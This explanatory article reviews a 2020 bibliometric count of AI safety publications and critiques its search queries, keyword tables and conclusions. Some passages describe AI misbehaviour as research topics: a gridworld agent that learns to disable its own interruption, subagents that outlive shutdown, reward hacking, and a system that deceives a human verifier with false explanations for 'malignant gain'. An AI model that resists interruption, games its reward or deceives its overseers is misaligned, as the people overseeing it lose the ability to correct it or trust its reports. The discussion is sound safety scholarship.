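# "AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens" (2020), a count of AI safety publications

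## What is the 2020 survey and what did it set out to measure?

*AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* is a six-page conference paper in which Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications on AI safety, research that aims to make artificial intelligence safe for humans. They found that this research had grown significantly since 2015, and that work on making AI systems understandable to people contributed most to the growth. They also reported a "severe lack" of research into concrete policies for AI. They judged value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals agree with human values, to be the most important topic in the long term.

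The three authors came from the Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing at the University of Zagreb, where Mislav Jurić was a student. They posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 12 February 2020 and a second on 9 July. They presented the peer-reviewed paper (Jurić, Šandić and Brčić, 2020) as a lecture at MIPRO, an international convention on information, communication and electronic technology held in Opatija, Croatia, from 28 September to 2 October 2020.

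### What a count of papers can measure

The survey uses bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of publications, keywords, journals or citations. Bibliometric researchers start from database records, which hold a paper's title, year, journal, authors and keywords, and often its abstract and references. They don't have to read the papers, so a small team can cover decades of literature, but the records contain little information about what the papers argue or how good they are. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a bibliometric review of studies on how far people trust AI, acknowledges this limitation, so its authors read the most cited works separately. Juric and colleagues did not read all the papers they counted, and they list this among their study's limitations.

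A slightly earlier count shows how much the results depend on the search terms. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading computing conferences and journals for terms such as "ethics", "privacy" and "unemployment". They dropped "control", because robotics researchers mostly use it to refer to control systems, and "social", because it mostly appeared in "social networks". They then removed the remaining false matches by hand. At the leading AI and robotics conferences, the terms never averaged more than about 0.012 matches per title, or roughly one match per eighty titles.

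That figure understates how often researchers discussed ethics. When Prates and colleagues could check abstracts, they found that an ethics term in the abstract also appeared in the title only 11.53% of the time, so a search of titles alone misses most papers that use the term. The rate for other AI terms was even lower, at 8.71%. Because title searches undercount both groups, the comparison between ethics and the rest of AI was more reliable than either number alone. In bibliometrics generally, comparisons between topics or years tend to be more reliable than absolute totals, provided that the search works about equally well for both.

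A count of papers measures research effort even less directly. The number of papers on a topic can double because twice as many people are working on it, but also because the same people are splitting their results into smaller papers, new journals have opened, or researchers have applied a fashionable label to work that already existed. The count also gives equal weight to a paper that took one student a month and one that took a large team three years.

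Some AI safety work never becomes a paper. Juric and colleagues point out that much interesting work appears only on preprint servers or in blogs and their comments, and that some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of their work. The problem persisted as the field grew. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a count of safety papers from AI companies, also misses unpublished research and anything the companies released in a form other than a paper.

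### The gap in earlier reviews

Juric and colleagues list 45 earlier surveys under nine subjects. Eight of the surveys cover AI safety in general, and each of the others covers a single part of the field. Juric and colleagues objected that these surveys described research without measuring it, so readers could not see which topics were growing or where a further contribution would be most valuable.

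The list uses the term "survey" loosely. Its only entry on safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without disastrous trials, is a true survey, a long 2015 review of safe reinforcement learning by Javier García and Fernando Fernández. But its only entry on interruptibility, people's ability to stop a running system, is a paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and three co-authors. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist being shut down. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced that work, presented corrigibility as a new problem area, so there was little literature yet to survey. Several entries under other subjects are research agendas, which set out what people ought to study next. The smaller topics therefore had even fewer true reviews than the list suggests.

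Juric and colleagues offer their count as a supplement to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which they call "enumerative and descriptive". Everitt, Lea and Hutter aimed to provide an accessible and current collection of references on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They go through the known problems and proposed solutions one by one, and cover predictions of when AGI might arrive and the state of public policy. They also chart which problems the research groups' agendas share.

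Everitt and colleagues write that the field had grown significantly since an extensive survey from 2014, a claim that a count of publications by year can test. They also set apart a group of problems that had received comparatively little attention. One is that an AI system might create subagents, meaning copies of itself or other helpers, which could keep running after its operators had shut the original down. The 2020 survey cannot show how much attention these problems received, because its searches did not cover subagents or any other problem in the group.

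The two works also differ in scope. Everitt and colleagues wrote about hypothetical future systems, while Juric and colleagues included a great deal of research on existing systems, such as programs that classify images or support medical decisions. The numbers from Juric and colleagues therefore do not show how much research had been done on the topics under each heading of the earlier review.

Parts of the field had already been counted. Prates and colleagues had covered ethics, in a paper that Juric and colleagues do not cite. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 review by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues that is in the list of 45, opens with a graph of publications on explainable AI by year. They took the data from Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, in December 2019, and concluded that interest in techniques for explaining AI models had spread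 through the research community only from 2017. Juric and colleagues added breadth by covering ethics, policy and nine technical topics in one study.

### The map of the field

To count a field one has to decide where it ends. Juric and colleagues divide AI safety into technical AI safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and then split the technical branch again:

- **Specification** defines the purpose of the system.
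- **Robustness** means designing systems that withstand disturbances.
- **Assurance** covers monitoring, understanding and controlling a system while it operates.

"AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens" took its division of the field into three areas from a post that Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues wrote for the safety research blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the post as "Building safe artificial intelligence", dated 27 September 2018. The announcement on the Alignment Forum, *new deepmind ai safety research blog*, quotes the DeepMind researchers as expecting their views to "evolve over time" and offering the three areas as "a useful categorisation", without claiming that each problem belongs in only one.

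The authors searched for publications in eleven areas of this map. The last column below shows how many of the 45 earlier works they list belong to each area; the remaining eight are general works.

| Area | Place in the map | What researchers in the area study | Earlier works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Separate branch | Moral questions about AI, including how machines should make moral decisions | 9 |
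| AI policy | Separate branch | Laws, institutions and other rules for AI | 6 |
| Fairness | Specification | How to keep automated decisions free of unjust bias | 3 |
| Value alignment | Specification | How to make a system's goals agree with human values | 4 |
| Reward hacking | Specification | How systems earn a high score while defeating the purpose of the task | 0 |
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness | How to withstand inputs that someone has designed to cause errors | 5 |
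| Safe exploration | Robustness | How a system can learn by trial and error without disastrous trials | 1 |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | How to behave well in conditions unlike those of training | 0 |
| Explainability and interpretability | Assurance | How to make a model's outputs or inner workings understandable to people | 8 |
| Interruptibility | Assurance | How to build systems that neither resist nor seek interruption | 1 |
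| Privacy | Assurance | How to protect the personal information that AI systems use or infer | 0 |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several of the technical areas with an imagined robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking. While trying out ways of mopping, it might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and safe exploration is the problem of preventing such trials. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, which is a case of distributional shift. The paper attributes reward hacking to a wrong objective. In the other two cases, the objective may be right, and the harm comes from what the robot has not yet learned. The survey likewise places reward hacking under specification and the other two under robustness.

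Interruptibility is harder to classify. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test worlds for learning agents and gave each world two scoring functions. The agent observes the reward function but not the performance function, which captures what the designers want. A problem is one of robustness if the agent fails even though the two functions are identical, and one of specification if they differ.

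In one of these worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point at every step. On its direct route is a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. Pressing a button off that route disables the interruption. This takes only a few extra steps, so an agent that maximises its reward learns to press the button. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, so the reward function doesn't match their intentions, which makes interruptibility a specification problem. Juric and colleagues put it under assurance, presumably because stopping a machine is a way of controlling it in operation. Both classifications are defensible, and the choice doesn't affect the paper's numbers, because it plots counts by area and gives no totals for specification, robustness and assurance.

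They do not explain their other placings either. Fairness fits reasonably well under specification, since someone has to decide what a fair outcome is before a system can be designed to produce one. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that fairness has no universal definition and that researchers disagree about which formal constraints are most appropriate. Privacy fits less well under assurance. Prates and colleagues describe one of the main worries, that a learning system can infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from public traces such as Facebook likes, even after someone has deleted those attributes from the data. This harms the people in the data, and it could continue even if an operator monitored and understood the system perfectly.

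Two of the survey's headings combine ideas that other researchers separate. The survey has a single area for interpretability and explainability, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish. They treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one that covers anything a model does to clarify its workings for a given audience. The survey also uses "AI policy" and "AI governance" interchangeably, although governance can have a broader meaning. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, defines it as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms and institutions as well as policies and laws.

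### A wide use of "AI safety"

Many researchers would define AI safety more narrowly. Amodei and colleagues, whose paper Juric and colleagues list among the general works on AI safety, say public discussions often use the term for the risk of accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems. They support work on privacy, fairness and policy but treat these as a different class of problem. CSET likewise says the term has come to refer mainly to technical research rather than legal, political or social research, though it also calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all". In a separate introduction, CSET keeps the division into robustness, assurance and specification but leaves out ethics and policy.

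Few people dispute that some explainability research belongs in AI safety, and CSET counts interpretability as one of its three main areas of AI safety. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that an interpretable model makes it easier to detect bias in the training data and to find small changes to an input that would alter a prediction. But they also describe doctors who need more than a bare prediction to support a diagnosis, and mention similar needs in finance and transport. Juric and colleagues searched for explainable and interpretable AI in general, whether or not a paper had anything to do with preventing harm. Their count could therefore treat a method for explaining a credit score to a bank's customer the same as a method for detecting dangerous goals in an advanced AI system.

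The survey's broad definition of AI safety matters most for the claim that the field was growing fast, because Juric and colleagues attribute the largest part of that growth to explainability. Later researchers have often counted more narrowly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for instance, a study of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences, measures safety and ethics research separately, whereas Juric and colleagues group them under one heading.

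## How did the authors find and count the papers?

Juric and colleagues searched for publications by keyword in three databases. Scopus and Web of Science are subscription services that index selected journals, conference proceedings and books, while Google Scholar is a free search engine for all kinds of scholarly writing. Web of Science had relatively little on such a new subject. Google Scholar had far more, including preprints, but the quality varied widely and the authors had few ways to explore the results. They considered Scopus a good compromise between volume and quality, and it allowed more flexible searches. They therefore adjusted their queries by hand on Scopus, then ran them in all three databases.

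The authors limited the search to publications from 1985 to 2019 and retrieved the data on 26 January 2020. Databases take time to add new publications, so a search that early in 2020 probably missed some from 2019.

The appendix lists all thirteen queries, including one for explainability, one for interpretability, and a general one for "AI safety" or "safe AI". The authors dropped some topics, such as verifiability (whether anyone can check that a system meets its specification), because they could not find a query that returned clean and relevant results. Researchers may therefore have been working on topics that the survey leaves out.

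Juric and colleagues do not say which of the three databases the plotted numbers come from, or how they combined the results. They do not mention removing duplicates, so if they added the results together, they would have counted many papers two or three times. They also do not say how they counted papers that matched the queries for two topics.

The text also doesn't give the total size of the corpus, the set of publications that the study counts. The most common keyword in one table has a count of 3,052, so the corpus presumably contains at least that many papers. The authors do report the mix of document types: 47.71% conference papers, 39.89% journal articles, 3.89% reviews, 3.57% books, 3.11% book chapters and 2.83% other documents. These add up to 101%, and rounding can explain at most 0.03 percentage points of the excess, so one of the figures probably contains a typo.

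### Purity and recall

The authors kept adjusting their queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were about the intended topic. They call this share "purity", which most researchers call precision. It differs from recall, the share of all relevant publications that a search finds.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a query returns 1,000 results, of which 900 are relevant, and that 3,000 relevant papers exist. Its purity is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%, but its recall is only 900 ÷ 3,000, or 30%. Anyone who knew both figures could work back to the true number of papers:

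relevant papers in existence = results × purity ÷ recall = 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3,000

Juric and colleagues did not estimate recall, so readers cannot make this correction. Recall is harder to measure than purity because it requires a list of relevant papers from another source. Raising purity also tends to lower recall, since the usual way to exclude irrelevant results is to require more search terms, which some relevant papers won't contain.

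A change in recall can also distort a comparison between years. If 30% of the researchers on a topic use the search term in one year and 60% use it five years later, the count doubles even if the amount of research stays the same.

The purity figure is uncertain because the authors don't report how many results they sampled. If 18 of 20 sampled results were relevant, the true purity could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With 180 relevant results out of 200, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. They also adjusted the queries until a sample reached the target, which makes it a little more likely that the final sample overstated the purity by chance. It is unclear whether each query passed the test separately, or whether anyone repeated the test on Google Scholar, where the same words can bring up very different results.

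### Four of the queries

The wording of the queries determines what each topic means in the survey. Four of them amount to the following conditions:

| Topic | What a publication's record must contain |
|---|---|
| Value alignment | Either "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and also both "artificial" and "ethics" |
| AI policy | Either "AI policy" or "AI governance" |
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
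| AI ethics | One of the phrases "AI ethics", "machine ethics", "friendly AI" and "good AI"; or "superintelligence" with "risk"; or "existential risk" with "AI" |

The AI policy query misses work that uses other names for the subject. Of the six earlier works that Juric and colleagues list under AI policy, only Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* has either search phrase in its title. The others have titles such as "Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence" and "Transparency and Algorithmic Governance". Some may still match through their abstracts or references, but a legal scholar writing about computers and liability in 1995 would have had little reason to use either phrase. A rise in this count could therefore come partly from researchers adopting a new label.

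For adversarial robustness, the authors searched only for "adversarial examples", the usual name for inputs designed to cause errors. Of the five surveys they list on this topic, two have the phrase in their titles and three refer instead to "adversarial attacks" or an "adversarial setting". The query probably still finds most of this research, because papers on such attacks nearly always cite others with "adversarial examples" in the title. It was not designed to find other work on robustness, such as research on sensors that break down or data with accidental errors. The authors used separate queries for safe exploration and distributional shift.

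The AI ethics query covers much more than ordinary ethics. It includes "friendly AI", an older name for a very powerful AI system that would be good for humanity, and existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. A technical paper on how to prevent a superintelligent system from causing a catastrophe would therefore count as AI ethics, and might not count as value alignment. Whether a paper is classed as AI ethics or technical safety depends partly on the words it uses. The term "good AI" could also bring in papers about computer opponents in video games.

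The value alignment query is the strictest of the four. The authors don't explain why they required "ethics", but "alignment problem" is also a common phrase in biology, where it refers to lining up DNA sequences, and the extra word would remove most of those papers. It would also remove technical papers on AI alignment that never mention ethics.

### A test on three papers the authors admired

Juric and colleagues describe three papers from 2018 as examples of the most interesting current work on value alignment. All three are about supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge unaided:

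- **Amplification.** Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a human expert split a hard question into easier ones, give these to copies of an AI model and combine the answers. The model learns to imitate the combined result, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.
- **Reward modelling.** Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning what a user wants from the user's feedback and then training an agent to achieve it. On harder tasks, agents that have already gone through this training would help the user evaluate the next one.
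- **Debate.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI agents to argue about a question while a human judges which of them has given the most true and useful information.

If the value alignment query worked well, it would match all three papers. The table shows where the query's terms occur in each paper's full text and references.

| Paper | "value alignment" or "alignment problem" | "artificial" | "ethics" | Match? |
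|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Absent | One cited title | Absent | No |
| Reward modelling | Abstract, text and references | References only | References only | Yes |
| Debate | Absent | A footnote and cited titles | Absent | No |

The paper on debate is clearly about AI safety. Irving and colleagues repeatedly call their method an approach to "AI alignment", but the query doesn't include that phrase. The reward modelling paper matches the query only because its authors cite works such as "Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence", which is about a question they explicitly leave aside.

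Scopus probably had no full record of any of the three papers anyway, since Juric and colleagues cite them as preprints. According to *Stay abreast of the research happening in your area*, a web page that Scopus's owner, Elsevier, had online in June 2019, the database took its content from publishers that an independent board had reviewed and selected. *Scopus Factsheet AG* (2023) mentions more than a million preprints, but describes them as available in individual authors' profiles. Google Scholar covers preprints, but the query's wording would still exclude two of the three papers there.

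Three papers are far too few to estimate recall. But the authors knew these papers and thought highly of them, so if their query missed two of them, it probably also missed a good deal of other technical alignment work.

### What "all fields" covers

For every topic except privacy, the authors searched all the fields in a Scopus record. According to Elsevier's help page *How can I best use the Advanced search?*, this search covers a paper's title, abstract and keywords, its authors' names and institutions, the journal or conference name, and the publisher. It also covers the reference list, including the authors, title, journal, year and web address of each cited work. The page does not list the body of the paper. Elsevier updated the page in August 2024, so some details may have been different in January 2020.

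A paper can therefore match a query because of something it cites. For example, if a medical statistician calls a model "interpretable" in an abstract and cites one article from the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the paper meets both conditions of the interpretability query, even if the model is an ordinary regression with no connection to AI. Similarly, an economics paper on credit risk that mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in passing would meet a condition for AI ethics.

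One paper can also match several topics. The reward modelling paper cites "Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples" and "Concrete problems in AI safety", so if Scopus had a full record of it, it would count under adversarial robustness and the general query as well as value alignment. It discusses adversarial inputs only as one of many difficulties.

The 90% purity target offers some protection against false matches through references. The authors sampled the results their queries returned, so they should have noticed if such matches were very common. The protection is weaker if they judged relevance leniently, for example by accepting papers that merely cite work on a topic, but they do not describe their standard.

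Searching references could also exaggerate growth. Any paper that cites a work with "adversarial examples" in its title matches the query. In a topic's early years there are few such works to cite, so nearly all the matches must come from the papers' own titles, abstracts and keywords. As the literature grows, the share of matches that come only from references is likely to rise, so the count can grow faster than the research. The survey's authors could have measured this effect by repeating each search on titles, abstracts and keywords alone.

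They did restrict the privacy query to those three fields. They give no reason, but "privacy" and "AI" are such common words that a wider search would probably have returned many irrelevant papers. The restriction makes privacy look smaller next to the other topics, because a search of all fields often returns more results than a search of particular ones, as Elsevier explains in *Search Tips*. So the survey's numbers for privacy and, say, fairness reflect a difference in method as well as any difference in research activity.

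### Research that never reached the databases

Even with better queries, the search would have missed work that researchers never formally published. Juric and colleagues note that ideas kept in blogs and comment threads are harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. The main difficulty for a count is that researchers in some topics publish informally more than others. Explainable AI researchers mostly publish in conferences and journals, which Scopus covers well. Long-term alignment researchers have often written for websites such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, so a database search is likely to understate their share of the field.

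Other researchers relied on this informal work and cited it in their papers. The reward modelling paper cites a LessWrong post, an essay on MIRI's website and the DeepMind blog post on which the 2020 survey based its map of the field. Papers on debate still cite such posts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites two Alignment Forum posts from 2020, one of them a progress report on the method, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites another from 2025. Posts like these can appear in the reference lists of papers in Scopus, but Scopus does not count them as publications.

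Work that an organisation keeps private is even harder to find. Juric and colleagues suggest that decisions not to publish might particularly affect the counts for interruptibility and reward hacking, which they regard as long-term topics.

### The limitations the authors state

Juric and colleagues name four limitations. Their queries may have led them to overestimate or underestimate the amount of research. Some fields publish less of their work in peer-reviewed outlets. The growing number of outlets may have inflated the counts. They relied on descriptive statistics and did not read all the papers.

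The limitation about queries covers the narrow wording of the searches for value alignment and AI policy, and the false matches that can come from references. But it is very general, and the authors don't say which topics they are likely to have undercounted or overcounted. They probably undercounted technical alignment, because that work is easy to miss, and overcounted AI ethics, because a passing citation can be enough for a paper to count. The limitation about peer review covers preprints, blogs and private research. None of the four limitations covers the unknown sample sizes, the treatment of duplicates, the way the databases were combined or the narrower search for privacy.

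The authors published every query, so other researchers can check much of this. Scopus lets them exclude records added after a given date, so they could come close to the database as it stood in January 2020. Their results would not match exactly, because Scopus gives a record a new date when it reprocesses it, and in the summer of 2025 Elsevier changed how Scopus interprets complex queries.

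## What did the counts show, and which conclusions rest on them?

The growth that Juric and colleagues found after 2015 was uneven. They plot the yearly counts for each area as graphs and describe the trends in words:

| Area | Trend up to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Explainability and interpretability | Strong growth, and the largest contribution to the growth of the whole field |
| AI ethics | Steady growth from 2003, much faster from 2010 |
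| Adversarial robustness | Strong growth |
| Value alignment | Strong growth, but few papers |
| Safe exploration | Few papers; described both as growing strongly and as just emerging |
| Fairness and privacy | Slight growth |
| AI policy | Almost nothing until 2018, then two years of strong growth |
| Distributional shift | Few papers; just emerging |
| Reward hacking and interruptibility | Few papers; just emerging, with less attention than other topics |

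The two descriptions of safe exploration may not conflict, since a topic that went from two papers a year to ten, for example, would have grown fivefold and still be tiny. The paper doesn't explain which was meant.

A topic's contribution to the field's growth depends on its size as well as its growth rate. For example, a hypothetical topic that grows from 1,000 papers to 1,500 adds 500 to the total, while one that grows from 10 to 50 adds only 40. Explainability could therefore contribute the most without being the fastest-growing topic.

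Some of the weaker trends may be artifacts of the searches. The fairness query required the word "ethics", so it would have missed technical papers on biased algorithms whose records didn't contain that word. The trend in AI policy is based on only two years, and the second year's count was probably incomplete.

Juric and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to near-term applications in areas such as transport, medicine, biology and robotics. That is plausible, but they didn't count papers by application. They also didn't compare safety research with AI research as a whole, which was also growing quickly. Their counts show that safety papers increased, but not that safety took up a larger share of researchers' attention.

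### Journals and keywords

The survey ranks the journals that published the most papers in technical AI safety and in AI ethics:

| Journal | Area | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Systems with Applications | Technical AI safety | 249 |
| IEEE Access | Technical AI safety | 237 |
| Neurocomputing | Technical AI safety | 200 |
| Information Sciences | Technical AI safety | 199 |
| Applied Soft Computing | Technical AI safety | 154 |
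| AI and Society | AI ethics | 32 |
| Ethics and Information Technology | AI ethics | 32 |
| Futures | AI ethics | 17 |
| Minds and Machines | AI ethics | 16 |
| Philosophy and Technology; Science and Engineering Ethics | AI ethics | 14 |

The leading technical journal published nearly eight times as many matching papers as either of the leading ethics journals. Juric and colleagues found too few papers on AI policy for a meaningful ranking.

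None of the five technical journals specialises in safety. *Expert Systems with Applications*, for instance, publishes practical uses of AI in industry, government and universities. *Visualization and Mapping of Knowledge and Science Landscapes* (2021), a study of 12,254 documents from that journal, lists its major topics as genetic algorithms, data mining, neural networks, classification, fuzzy logic and clustering, among others. Several of these also appear in the survey's table of the tools and techniques that researchers used most, which Juric and colleagues compiled from the papers' keywords:

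| Count | Keyword |
|---|---|
| 3,052 | Machine learning |
| 2,089 | Classification |
| 1,910 | Deep learning |
| 1,289 | Forecasting |
| 1,112 | Feature extraction |
| 1,017 | Decision trees |
| 929 | Fuzzy systems |
| 899 | Optimization |
| 763 | Clustering algorithms |
| 738 | Genetic algorithms |
| 636 | Knowledge-based systems |

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is missing from the listed techniques. It is central to research on safe exploration and reward hacking, and Juric and colleagues themselves call it very important for value alignment. If they treated it like the other techniques, its absence means that fewer than 636 papers had it as a keyword.

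General keywords such as "machine learning" and "classification" don't distinguish safety research from other research. A safety paper, such as a study of how to fool an image classifier, could carry both. But "forecasting", "classification" and "feature extraction" were also prominent among the keywords of 7,335 articles on industrial uses of machine learning, which Loayza-Delgado, Tejada-Montalvo and colleagues mapped in *Machine learning in industrialization* (2025).

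The papers' authors may not have chosen all of the counted keywords. According to Elsevier's help page *How do Author keywords and Indexed keywords work?*, Scopus stores the keywords that authors choose alongside standardised ones that it assigns from thesauri. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* doesn't specify which kind it counted. If it counted the assigned ones, a paper could appear under "forecasting" even if its authors never used the word.

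### Why fuzzy systems rank so high

"Fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" are more revealing, because few people would expect them near the top of a list of AI safety techniques. A fuzzy system follows rules in everyday terms, such as "if the room is warm, run the fan fast", and treats "warm" as a matter of degree, so a room at 25 °C might count as 0.6 warm on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey found roughly one paper with the keyword "fuzzy systems" for every two with "deep learning".

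The likely explanation is the word "interpretability", which fuzzy-systems researchers were using long before explainable AI became popular. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) says interpretability "has long been a central concept" in fuzzy logic. Researchers wanted rules that people could read, but making a system more accurate often means adding so many rules that they become hard to follow. *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019), a review of three decades of this work, describes how researchers used genetic algorithms to balance accuracy and readability. These algorithms create many candidate systems, keep the best and recombine them. This could account for some of the papers with "genetic algorithms" as a keyword.

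*A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, an earlier count, searched Scopus in October 2017 for publications with words such as "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "explainable" in their titles or keywords. It concluded that about a third of the contributions to explainable AI came from the fuzzy logic community.

The list of journals is further evidence of this. *Citation Analysis of Fuzzy Set Theory Journals* (Alfaro-García, Merigó and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of papers on fuzzy methods at 37% for *Applied Soft Computing*, 28.5% for *Information Sciences* and 22.2% for *Expert Systems with Applications*, three of the survey's top five technical journals. These percentages cover everything the journals published, so the share among papers that matched the survey's queries could be higher or lower.

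A substantial part of the technical corpus was therefore probably applied machine learning and fuzzy modelling by people who did not think of themselves as working on safety. The survey doesn't give the numbers needed to estimate how much. Its 90% purity target would not have kept such papers out, because a paper on readable fuzzy rules for predicting electricity demand is about interpretability and would pass the authors' check as a correct result.

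Research on fuzzy systems probably affected the size of the explainability count more than its recent growth. That research was already well established by 2015, whereas the wider interest in explainability that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues measured began only in 2017. So the steep rise at the end of the period probably reflects the newer explainable AI research, much of it on deep learning.

Juric and colleagues read the keywords differently, as a sign that fuzzy and knowledge-based systems were gaining popularity because researchers had begun to propose them as complements to deep learning. Knowledge-based systems reason from facts and rules that people have written down, so they could supply some of the transparency that deep learning lacks. Some researchers were interested in such combinations, but the keyword table gives totals without years, so it can't show a rise in popularity.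 These methods were also far from new. *A profile of information systems research published in expert systems with applications* (2011) shows that fuzzy expert systems and knowledge-based systems were already the most used methods in the journal's papers from 1995 to 2008. Juric and colleagues could have tested their reading by plotting the keywords by year and checking how often they appeared with "deep learning".

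Fuzzy systems may also be less transparent than their supporters believe. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) has a section on "the myth of interpretability". A person may understand one rule, but an accurate model usually has many, which can carry different weights and interact in complicated ways. When a computer derives the rules from data, it also adjusts the meaning of a term like "warm" to improve its predictions, and the new meaning may no longer match what people mean by the word.

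### Which conclusions the counts support

The survey's main conclusions differ a good deal in how much they owe to the counts:

| Conclusion | Support from the counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research grew significantly after 2015 | Good, for the number of papers | Several topics with different queries rose together, though the search of reference lists may have exaggerated the rise |
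| Explainability contributed most to the growth | Good for explainability in general, weak for safety | Many of the papers probably had no connection with safety |
| Reward hacking and interruptibility received little attention | Weak | Much of this work appeared outside the databases or stayed private |
| AI policy research was negligible until 2018 | Weak | The query covered only two phrases, both of them fairly new |
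| Fuzzy and knowledge-based systems were gaining popularity | Very weak | The keyword totals don't show change over time |
| Explainability may be of little use for safety in the long term | None: a judgement | It depends on arguments about deception and human understanding |
| Value alignment is the most important topic in the long term | None: a judgement | It depends on an argument about very capable AI systems |
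| Concrete policy proposals are severely lacking | None: a judgement | Someone would have to read the papers to find out |

A judgement can still be right, but it has to stand on its own arguments.

### The doubt about explainability

Juric and colleagues doubted the long-term value of explainability, the topic that contributed most to the field's growth. One reason was that a system working against the people who rely on its explanations could give them one that is plausible but false. The other was that some ideas, for example in future science, may be too advanced for people to understand, so any explanation simple enough to follow would be too far from the truth to be useful.

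Brcic, who co-wrote the survey, took the first point further with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Their 2021 paper, *Impossibility Results in AI*, reviewed proofs and conjectures about what AI systems, or the people trying to control them, cannot do. Yampolskiy had argued in 2019 that no explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system could be both fully accurate and comprehensible. He treated an explanation as a kind of mathematical proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy noted that this argument did not cover whether an explanation was truthful when the listener had incomplete information, and they added a result about dishonest systems.

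In this account, a decision-maker reaches a decision, an explainer explains it, and a verifier uses the explanation to accept or reject the decision. The only perfectly correct explanation would be a complete record of the computation, or something equivalent. The verifier can't follow such a record, so the explainer has to simplify it. Many simplified explanations fit the same decisions, and the verifier can't tell which of them is true without further information or assumptions.

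Suppose a bank's system refuses loans to everyone from one district, and so far all the applicants from that district, and no others, have had low incomes. Low income and district would then explain the refusals equally well. A system that benefited from misleading the bank's reviewer could cite income when the real reason was the district.

Brcic and Yampolskiy call the reward for such deception the "malignant gain". They write it as f(D, C), where D is the decision and C is the verifier's verdict. If the decision-maker explains itself, it can choose both the decision and the explanation, A, so its problem is to

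maximise f(D, V(A)),

where V(A) is the verdict that the explanation produces. If someone else provides the explanation, the decision-maker controls only the decision and has to predict the explainer as well as the verifier. In both cases, the malignant gain increases as the decision-maker's understanding of the other parties improves. Personalised explanations make this worse, because a system needs information about its users to tailor an explanation to them, and it can use the same information to deceive them.

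The paper only sketches a proof of the "unfairness of explainability", and the result applies only to a verifier with no other way to choose between explanations. The bank's reviewer, for example, could test an explanation by submitting a fictitious application from a wealthy resident of the district. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, which gives them part of the record of the computation. Such checks can expose some false explanations, though a capable enough system might anticipate them. The result is a good reason not to accept a system as safe based on its explanations alone, but it doesn't show that explainability research is useless for safety.

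### The case for value alignment

Juric and colleagues write that value alignment "continues its sudden growth from relative obscurity". Fast growth from a low starting point says very little about a topic's importance. In the July version of the paper, they added an argument to the conclusion that does not depend on the counts:

1. AI agents whose values agree with people's have no incentive to harm them.
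2. Other safeguards offer no general guarantee against agents that are more capable than the people using them.
3. Value alignment is therefore the most important topic in the long term.

The argument draws on a real difference between the two approaches. A locked-down computer or a human monitor has to withstand whatever the agent tries, which gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. An agent that shares people's goals wouldn't try to get past the safeguards.

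The first premise covers only harm that an agent has a reason to cause. An agent with exactly the right goal can still do harm by accident, like the cleaning robot with the wet mop, so it would also need safe exploration and robustness to unfamiliar conditions.

It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent's values to agree with people's, because people disagree with one another. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite Arrow's theorem, a result from economics that no voting system can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. They add that a single person's short-term and long-term values can conflict, as when an athlete suffers now to do well later.

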